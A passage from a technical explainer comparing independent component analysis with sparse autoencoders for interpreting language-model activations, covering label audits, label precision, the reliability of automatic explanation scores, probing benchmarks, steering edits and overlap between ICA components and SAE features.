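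### The second expert audit

The expert who revised C17's label audited all 127 labels in which the first annotators had high confidence. For each label, the expert inspected the component's evidence, wrote new sentences meant to activate the component, along with matched controls, and ran them all through the model. The expert then rated the support for the label from 0 to 10 and suggested a more precise wording where possible. The expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, and rejected none. Of the 127 labels, 112 scored 8 or more.

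These ratings depend on what "supported" means. C17's original label scored 9, although the auditor concluded that the component responds to a period. "Water, Removed" scored 8, although the auditor shortened it to "water token". A high rating shows that a label points to the right examples, but not that it names the right property or the right length of text.

The change is clearest among the 16 high-confidence labels that Liu and Han had classed as sentence components. Four of these were in GPT-2, and the auditor tied all four to particular tokens. The auditor changed two labels about citations to describe the period after a title in a reference. "Sentence start" was changed to a capitalised token at the start of a sentence, and "If-condition" to "then" or a comma after such a condition. In Gemma, the auditor changed a label for polynomials to one for the minus sign in them. In Qwen, "Contrast,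 Opposition" became "contrast continuation token".

Some revisions did not narrow the label. "Have" became the auxiliary verb in the forms "have", "has" and "had", "Smiley emoji" became emoji and emoticons in general, and "Gaming language" became "video-game discourse", which means nearly the same thing. But the revisions of the sentence labels suggest that the first audit overstated how many components respond to whole sentences. The labels rated 7 or less include several broad ones, such as "Reproductive health" and "Expecting additional parallel elements".

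The design also made agreement with the original label more likely, because the auditor saw that label before writing the activating sentences and the controls, and then judged the results. Someone who has just read "citation" will naturally write citations, and may not think to end one with a semicolon. The audit left out the 23 components with medium, low or no confidence. If all of those counted as failures, the share of supported labels would fall from 95% of 127 to 81% of 150.

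A stricter audit would split the work between people. One person would write test sentences from the label alone, to test whether it is usable without inside knowledge. Another, using only the top examples, would describe what the component responds to, to check whether two readers independently arrive at the same property. Including some labels that belong to other components would also help, because an auditor who never rejects a label may be lenient.

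### Precision on running text

Contrastive tests usually contain about as many activating sentences as controls. But in ordinary text, a component is inactive on nearly every token, so the same error rate means something very different.

Suppose a component is active on one token in 1,000. Its label correctly picks out 95% of the active tokens and wrongly picks out 5% of the inactive ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of the tokens that the label picks out are active. In a million tokens of running text, the numbers are very different:

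| | Tokens | Picked out by the label |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 1,000 | 950 |
| Inactive | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Precision is the share of the picked-out tokens that are active. Here it is

$$\frac{950}{50{,}900}\approx 1.9\%.$$

The component is inactive on about 98% of the tokens that fit its label. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of those tokens to be active. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, an analyst would need about 3,000 random inactive tokens with no false alarms. Writing that many control sentences for one component is impractical.

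SAE features can be even rarer. Paulo and colleagues put the share of relevant contexts that activate a feature at less than 0.01%. At a rate of 0.01%, the label in the example would have a precision of 0.2%.

Labels that name a theme are especially prone to low precision. If a reference is 40 tokens long and C17 is active only on the period after the title, the label "citation" covers 40 tokens for every active one, so its precision is at most 2.5%, even if every reference in the corpus activates the component. The narrower label "period after the title in a reference" could come close to 100% on the same text.

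An analyst can test a label directly on random text. The analyst chooses a threshold for "active" and uses documents that were not part of the fit or the labelling, which for Liu and Han's components means documents outside Pile-10k. The test uses two samples. The first contains tokens that fit the label, whatever their score, and the share of them above the threshold is the label's precision. The second contains tokens above the threshold, whatever they are about, and the share of them that fit the label is its hit rate. In 200,000 tokens, a component that is active on one token in 1,000 has about 200 active tokens for the second sample. A program can find the tokens above the threshold, but a person or a language model has to judge which tokens fit the label.

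Random text has the opposite weakness, because it rarely contains the close alternatives, such as a riverbank, that an analyst can focus on when writing sentences for the test. An analyst needs both kinds of text and should report their results separately, because a single average would depend mostly on how many of each were in the test.

### How much an automatic score depends on the test

Testing every label by hand on hundreds of tokens is impractical, so most researchers use the automatic simulation, detection and fuzzing scores described above. Several 2026 studies examine whether these scores measure the label or something else about the test.

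*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much a feature's score changes when the researcher changes an arbitrary part of the procedure. It uses SAEs trained on the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 features per experiment. The experiments vary the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the language model that writes the label (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), and the wording of the label. Gemini Flash does all the scoring.

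The main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

It is close to 1 if some features always score high and others always score low. It is around 0 if a feature's score predicts its next score no better than it predicts a different feature's score, and an estimate can be slightly negative. The table gives the values for Pythia, then Apertus.

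| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores are consistent when only the label's wording changes, so they depend on the label's meaning. But drawing new examples from the same text can completely change how the features rank by score. In Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. In Apertus, the text collection accounted for 50% of the variance in detection scores, and the type of SAE for 11%.

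Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across all four text collections, even though the scores of individual features changed a great deal. A mean over hundreds of components may therefore be usable even when the score of a single label is not. This matters for ICA because simulation, the best of the three tests for telling a word from a passage, is also among the most sensitive to the choice of examples.

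Some of the instability is legitimate, since a feature for legal language may be harder to recognise in computer code than in court opinions. That explanation is weaker for the changes in ranking between the Pile and C4, which are both broad collections. The intraclass correlation is also low when all the features are about equally easy to explain, even if the scores contain little noise. The study used one scoring model and one layer per language model, so the exact percentages may not hold for other scoring models or layers.

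The obvious remedy is to average over several draws. If one draw has a reliability of $r$ and the errors are independent, the average of $k$ draws has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

For detection in Pythia, $r$ is 0.18, and it takes 14 draws to reach 0.75, which the study counts as good. For simulation, the estimates are negative, so the formula gives no sufficient number of draws. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating the evaluation with new draws before interpreting any score, and treating an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as a warning.

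### Scores that need no label

A score can also be stable and high for reasons unrelated to the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how well simple rules do using information about how a test item was put together, but not the label or the text. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia.

In these runs, activating passages had an average of 1.9 marked tokens and inactive ones had 3.6. The software marks only strongly active tokens in activating passages, but it sets the number of marks in inactive ones by counting all active tokens, including weak ones. A rule that was given the number of marks in the inactive passages and only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

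A rule that was not given that number, and looked only at the unlabelled marks in each run, still reached 90.2% on 500 further features, compared with 84.4% for the language models. Another rule answered "yes" whenever the marks formed a single unbroken stretch, and reached 92.4% on the original features. This rule's success is a particular concern for components that span a passage, because ten marked tokens in a row would stand out against scattered marks, whatever the label.

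Simulation has a similar problem, because a rule that ignores the label can score well. Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the peak, so 91.3% of the activating ones peak at the ninth token. A rule that predicts activity only at that token had an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. On a smaller set of features, the rule reached 0.72. Given the labels, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.39 on that set, and Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given answers, reached 0.48.

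Chen then built a fairer test from 64-token passages, with the peak at a random place in the activating ones. The middle-token rule's score fell to practically zero. Jev's correlation was 0.33 when given the correct labels and 0.01 when given labels swapped between features, so its score on these passages did depend on the label. For Llama, the figures were 0.19 and 0.02.

These results concern how high the scores are more than how they rank the features. When Chen gave the inactive passages the same pattern of marks as the activating ones, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the accuracy of a Llama 3.1 70B scorer hardly changed, so the scorer had apparently not been using the marks as a shortcut. Chen also found no proof that the shortcuts had put features in the wrong order, though that test covered only 49 features and would have missed a moderate effect.

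An automatic test of ICA labels can avoid most of these problems by cutting passages at random offsets and copying the mark patterns of active passages onto inactive ones. It should also score every component with a label from a different component. If the wrong label scores nearly as well, the score is not evidence for the component's own label.

Chen's analysis of simulation scores is useful for telling words from passages. The correlation $r$ between predicted and actual activity splits into two parts:

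$$r=\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w+\eta\hat\eta\;r_b.$$

Here $r_w$ measures agreement about which tokens within a passage are more active than the rest, and $r_b$ measures agreement about which passages are more active on average. $\eta^2$ is the share of the actual variance that lies between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. Of Jev's 0.33, 0.285 came from within passages and 0.045 from between them.

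A label for a single word should get most of its score from within passages. For a component that stays active throughout financial articles, $\eta$ is close to 1, so almost all of the score has to come from the second term. Reporting only the part from within passages, to guard against inflated scores, would give a correct label for such a component a score near zero. Reporting both parts avoids this. If their relative sizes don't fit the label, that suggests the label describes the wrong length of text.

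### Finding out what went wrong

A low score can mean either that the label is bad or that the component has no clear meaning. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual tool for telling these cases apart and applies it to 16,384 SAE features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models each label every feature, and each label gets a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. The tool shows the nine scores for each feature alongside the examples and the phrases on which the labels agree.

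Experts then sort the features into five categories. A feature may be well explained, or it may be one of a pair that divides a single concept arbitrarily. The labels may omit a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word, or a pattern in the context, such as the topic. Or the examples may have nothing in common, in which case a better label won't help. A classifier trained on the experts' decisions sorts the remaining features.

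C17's original label, "Scientific research, citation", would belong under missed surface patterns. Kim and colleagues suggest looking for a high detection score together with a low fuzzing score, which indicates that a label describes the context but overlooks the particular tokens. C17's label would help a scorer find passages with references, but it gives little reason to accept a period as correctly marked. Paulo and colleagues note that the reverse pattern suggests a label that names the tokens but not their context. Both scores vary so much between draws that an analyst should rely on a difference only if it recurs.

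Agreement between labels is limited evidence that they are correct, because three language models given the same reference lists would probably all produce the label "citation". Kim and colleagues recognise that models can share biases and use fuzzing and detection scores as a further check, but a single Llama model does all the scoring and also produces one of the three labels.

Their interface shows experts the examples before the labels, so that they can look for a pattern themselves before reading a model's interpretation. The second audit of ICA labels did not do this. An expert who started with C17's examples would have had a better chance of noticing the period.

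## Testing whether the model uses a component, and comparing with sparse autoencoders

A label that passes tests on new text predicts when a component's score is high. Showing that the score contains useful information takes separate evidence, and so does showing that the model would write something different without the component.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The label describes when the component is active | Scores on text that the labeller did not use |
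| The component carries information about some property | A classifier that predicts the property from the score |
| The model's later computation depends on the component | A change in the model's output when an analyst changes the score |

For example, a component labelled "Letter B" is among the five strongest in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small at Maya's grassy bank. A classifier could probably use its score to recognise words that begin with B. But if no later layer uses the component's direction, removing the component would not change the model's output.

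### Sparse probing

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of benchmarks for comparing SAEs, and Liu and Han ran two of them on ICA. One of the two, sparse probing, measures how well a few components or features predict a property of a text, such as whether a news article is about world affairs.

The program first computes every component's score at every token of the article. It then splits each score $s$ into two non-negative numbers,

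$$f^+=\max(s,0),\qquad f^-=\max(-s,0),$$

so that the two sides of a component count as separate features and can't cancel out. It averages each side over the tokens of the article. From the training articles, it picks the $k$ sides whose averages differ most between world news and other news. Finally, it trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on those $k$ numbers and tests it on new articles.

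The averaging favours components that stay active over long stretches. Suppose a component scores 20 on the word "minister" and 0 on every other word, and "minister" appears once in 30% of world-news articles and once in 5% of the others. If each article has 100 tokens, the component's average is 0.06 for world news and 0.01 for the rest. A component that scores 1 on every token of world news and 0 elsewhere would show a difference 20 times as large. The probe may therefore leave out a component that has a good one-word label. Averaging may also favour ICA over SAEs, because SAEs set weak activity to zero first.

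Liu and Han ran the test on eight datasets and two layers of each model. ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA and ITDA, which builds a dictionary of directions with very little training. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ICA also did better than Matryoshka SAEs cut down to smaller dictionaries, so a smaller dictionary alone doesn't explain ICA's results.

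The comparison with PCA is the most informative of these because full-size ICA and PCA fits hold the same information in different coordinates. A linear probe on all the signed scores could therefore do equally well with either, so ICA's advantage at small $k$ means that it concentrates the information in fewer coordinates.

The comparison with SAEs is harder to interpret because Liu and Han published their results as curves, without a table of values. For scale, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives figures for public SAEs. In GPT-2 layer 6, the probe's accuracy was 0.70 with one SAE feature, 0.78 with two and 0.82 with five. In Gemma layer 12, the accuracies were 0.76, 0.80 and 0.87.

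The useful range of scores on this test is narrow. In a reduced version, the trained Gemma SAE reached 0.86 with five features, and even an SAE with random weights reached 0.74. Chanin also repeated the benchmark with different random seeds on a larger Gemma SAE. Judging by those runs, a difference between two single runs has to exceed 0.035 with one feature, or 0.012 with five, to mean much. Liu and Han didn't include random directions in their comparison, which would show how much of ICA's accuracy comes from choosing the best few of hundreds or thousands of candidates.

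Sparse probing also depends only on how a method reads the activations. When Chanin shuffled the directions that the Gemma SAE writes with, its probing accuracy stayed at 0.86. A good probing result for ICA is therefore evidence about its reading map but not its writing map.

### Targeted probe perturbation

The other benchmark, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removes features and measures which information disappears with them. In Liu and Han's example, the program trains one probe for each class of news. For a target class such as world news, it finds the $N$ component sides most associated with that class and sets them to zero. It recombines the two sides of each component into a signed score, $s=f^+-f^-$, and converts the edited scores back into an activation with the writing map. It then runs all the probes again. The result is

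$$\text{TPP}=\text{drop on the target probe}-\text{average drop on the other probes}.$$

If the accuracy of the world news probe falls from 95% to 75%, and the other probes' accuracy falls by 3 points on average, the TPP score is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. A method scores well if its features affect one class but not the others.

Setting a score to zero switches an SAE feature off but only moves an ICA component to its average.

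ICA did better than the public SAEs at small and medium $N$, but at large $N$ the SAEs matched it and sometimes did better. Liu and Han attribute this to the difference in dictionary size. A full-size fit of GPT-2 Small has 1,536 component sides in each layer, so removing 500 removes almost a third of them and inevitably harms the other classes. Removing 500 features from an SAE with 32,000 removes less than 2%.

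Chanin's figures for public SAEs suggest another reason for ICA's early lead. The table gives the SAEs' mean TPP scores over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Features removed | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.037 ± 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.088 ± 0.006 | 0.138 ± 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.147 ± 0.009 | 0.220 ± 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.337 ± 0.009 | 0.400 ± 0.006 |

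Removing ten SAE features has almost no selective effect. This could be because the SAE spreads world news over hundreds of narrow features, such as one for elections and another for ceasefires, while ICA uses a few broad components. So ICA's lead at small $N$ may reflect how finely each method divides a topic more than how well it divides it.

### Can the benchmark be trusted?

Chanin recommends not using TPP to evaluate SAEs at all. In his tests, TPP scores at $N$ of 50 or more fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

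He also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, so he could measure how well each SAE had recovered them. With $N=10$, the correlation between an SAE's TPP score and the accuracy of its directions was −0.03. As a control, he ran TPP on features too rare for SAEs of that size to learn. A sensible benchmark should show no correlation there, but TPP's was 0.42. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for properties that the SAEs could represent.

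Liu and Han cite this audit and say that they use TPP as one diagnostic among several. ICA leads in all three models, so random variation is unlikely to explain the result. But if an untrained SAE can beat a trained one on TPP, a high score is poor evidence that ICA's directions are closer to the features the model uses. Chanin tested SAEs and not ICA, but there is no obvious reason the benchmark would be more trustworthy for ICA.

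He found that the most reliable benchmark was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. It would be a natural next test for ICA, although even this version did not reliably distinguish variants of the same SAE design.

Even if TPP worked perfectly, it would not show whether the model uses a component. A probe is a separate classifier that an analyst trains on the activations. Damaging the information the probe relies on shows where that information is, but the model's later layers may get the same information from other directions or not need it.

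### Changing what the model writes

The direct test of whether the model uses a component is to change the component's score while the model is running and see what happens to the output. No one has published such a test on labelled ICA components. *Future projects* lists practical steering as still to be tried, and says that edits need to remain stable outside the benchmarks and compete with strong methods designed for the task.

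The closest existing result is from Liu and colleagues, who used ICA to group neurons. They found small groups that a model needs, and they matched the original model's performance while keeping fewer than a tenth of the neurons in the part of each layer they studied. But they switched off whole neurons, which affects everything those neurons contribute to, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model uses the "after" component in the way its label suggests.

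*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) provides a useful template. It takes a direction $d$ that separates languages and either adds a multiple of it to the activation or removes the activation's projection onto it:

$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d.$$

It compares the steering with random directions of exactly the same length, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model.

This formula uses one direction for both reading and writing, so it needs changing for ICA. In the earlier example of components A and B, A writes (1, 0), B writes (1, 1), and a token with scores of 2 and 3 has the activation (5, 3). Projecting out A's reading direction gives (4, 4), which removes A but raises B's score from 3 to 4. Subtracting what A wrote gives (3, 3), where A is zero and B is still 3. With row normalisation, the correct edit is

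$$x'=x-\|x\|\,s_j\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the column of the writing map for component $j$. The edit slightly changes the activation's length, so an analyst who scores the result again with normalisation will find small changes in the other components too.

An analyst should be able to predict from a component's label how editing the component will change the model's output. If the label of the financial component in layer 6 of GPT-2 is right, removing the component at "bank" in "Maya stopped at the bank to" should make "deposit" and "withdraw" less likely as the next word. The analyst can compare this effect with that of equally large edits that remove other components at the same token. Adding the financial component at "library" should make financial words more likely. It is best to keep the edited scores within the range that occurs in ordinary text, since a component whose score never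 exceeds 22 in the corpus could have quite unnatural effects at 100.

Looking only for the expected words could miss other changes in the model's output. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) removes groups of SAE features, such as those for China's currency, and measures how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens shifts. The model's errors after a removal can also help refine a label. With the group for a word's first letter removed, the model still had a signal for extracting the word's other letters, which suggests that the group is specific to first letters.

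The model may use a component even if removing it has no effect, because other components, or earlier financial words in the passage, may supply the same information. Removing several financial components together would help show whether the component is redundant or unused.

Clear labels are a poor guide to which components will affect the output. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared how easy their features were to describe with how well they steered the models. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation disappeared. They compared whole SAEs, so individual features could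 behave differently. Still, anyone steering with ICA would do better to choose components by their measured effect than by how clear their labels are.

### How far ICA and SAE directions overlap

Another way to judge ICA components is to check whether an SAE finds the same ones. Liu and Han compared each component's writing direction with those in a public SAE for the same layer and found the one with the highest absolute cosine similarity. In all three models, most components had a moderate match, and a minority had a very weak or very strong one.

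For each model, they give the weakest, median and strongest match among the audited components. They also checked whether the matching SAE feature was active where the component's score was highest, and how it ranked there among all SAE features.

| Model | Component's label | Cosine | SAE feature's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Water, Removed | 0.10 | Inactive |
| GPT-2 | After | 0.44 | 1 |
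| GPT-2 | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | 14 |
| Gemma | 71 in No. | 0.09 | Inactive |
| Gemma | Accusation of bad behavior | 0.43 | 33 |
| Gemma | Female-centered narrative | 0.73 | 3 |
| Qwen | Certain name | 0.08 | Inactive |
| Qwen | Study protocol | 0.42 | 1 |
| Qwen | Either/or, whether/or | 0.68 | 3 |

The weakest matches are no better than chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 32,000 others. Liu and Han interpret such components as structure that no single SAE feature captures well. However, the annotators had low confidence in the labels for the Gemma and Qwen examples, and both have an excess kurtosis of 1 or less. These two may be close to noise, rather than structure that the SAEs missed.

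"Water, Removed" is a better candidate because its label has high confidence. But an SAE with 32,000 features very likely has one for "water". A different feature, with a direction further from the component's, may well respond to the word. A better test than comparing directions would be to search for the SAE feature whose activity best correlates with the component's score over many tokens.

A component and an SAE feature can agree closely even when their cosine is moderate. The SAE feature nearest to the "after" component has a cosine of 0.44 with it, an angle of 64 degrees, yet it was the most active SAE feature at that component's top example. A moderate cosine could also mean that one component combines several SAE features. If a component's direction is the equal sum of five perpendicular directions, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, which is close to the median examples.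 Trying to rebuild each component from a few SAE features would show how often this happens.

### Using a close match to check a label

When an ICA component and an SAE feature match closely, their labels should agree. If they don't, at least one label should be rechecked. For example, C510 in layer 24 of Gemma is labelled "female-centered narrative", but the nearest SAE feature, F9501, with a cosine of 0.73, was described by Neuronpedia as "positive affirmations and encouragement".

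Liu and Han measured F9501's activation on sentences about people and their interests. The original sentence was "She's passionate about books, travel, beauty, and all things cheese."

| | Books, travel, beauty, cheese | Cars, football, video games |
|---|---|---|
| **She** | 99.5 | Not reported |
| **He** | 77.0 | 40.75 |

All three sentences are equally positive, so a feature for encouragement should respond about equally to each. The results count against Neuronpedia's label, but they only partly support "female-centered narrative". Changing the pronoun lowered the activation by 22.5, and changing the interests lowered it by a further 36.25. The feature may respond to topics that are common in writing by or about women, or to the style of a lifestyle blog. Also testing "She's passionate about cars, football, and video games" would help separate the effects of pronoun and topic.

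Stronger evidence comes from C510's top example, a complaint that a referee wronged the tennis player Serena Williams. F9501 reached 118 there, higher than on any of the three test sentences, although the passage contains nothing encouraging.

Liu and Han also question Neuronpedia's public label for the SAE feature closest to C142 in layer 10 of GPT-2. Neuronpedia describes the feature as responding to numbers and symbols in mathematics or programming, but it also responds to repeated or template-like text outside code. This fits C142's label, "conditional repetition", though the annotators had only low confidence in that label. The comparison therefore shows that the SAE label is incomplete, but not what should replace it.

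### The limit on the number of components

The main theoretical objection to ICA is that it can find at most $d$ components, so if superposition is right, most of a model's features can't have a component of their own.

To see what happens to the labels, suppose a two-dimensional space contains three rarely active features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. ICA can return only two perpendicular components. If one component lies along the first feature, the scores are as follows when each feature is active with a strength of 10.

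| Active feature | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | +10 | 0 |
| Second | −5 | +8.7 |
| Third | −5 | −8.7 |

The positive side of component 1 would get a clean label for the first feature, and the two sides of component 2 would get clean labels for the second and third. But the negative side of component 1 responds to both the second and third features, and an annotator might struggle to find what they have in common. Having two sides per component thus lets ICA represent slightly more features than it has components, but some sides respond to a mix of features. Mixing would be far more common with 30,000 features in 768 dimensions.

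Mixing, like ICA's preference for rare properties, is a reason not to conclude much from a missing component. Liu and Han accept this limit and suggest trying overcomplete ICA, a family of variants that can return more components than there are dimensions.

SAEs were designed to avoid ICA's limit on the number of components. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE as ICA with an added noise model, which allows the dictionary to have more entries than the space has dimensions. But the entries in a larger dictionary are not necessarily all real features of the model. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features recurred when they trained the same SAE from different random seeds. Some of an SAE's extra detail may therefore be specific to one training run. There is still no corresponding figure for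 ICA.

### When to use which

The clearest reason to start with ICA is that it needs far less data and storage than an SAE. According to Liu and Han, the Gemma Scope SAEs took about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, ICA's reading map contains about 5 million numbers, compared with 75 million in an SAE with 16,000 features.

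Gemma Scope is an extreme case because it comprises hundreds of SAEs. Training an SAE for a small model takes fairly little compute. Lawson and colleagues trained most of theirs, each covering every layer of a small model, in 12 to 24 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and the larger ones in up to three days on a data-centre card. ICA also becomes harder to run as models grow, because Liu and Han's program loads all the activations into memory at once. A million activations with 5,000 coordinates each take up 20 gigabytes before any computation begins.

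ICA is most useful when a model has no public SAEs, or when an analyst wants a separate fit for an unusual kind of text. It gives a manageable list of components to browse and can show which layers are worth studying more closely. Hugging Face hosts a fit for Qwen 3.5 9B Base, a larger model than any in the original paper.

An SAE is better for distinctions finer than ICA's components capture, such as that between depositing money and withdrawing it. Where a good public SAE exists, it makes sense to use both methods, since the SAE needs no extra training and its labels can be used to check ICA's.

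If the analyst already knows which property to look for, other methods may work better than ICA or SAEs. Chanin cites studies in which ordinary classifiers trained on the activations outperformed probes built on SAE features, and in which prompting steered models better than SAEs did. ICA and SAEs are more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to look for.
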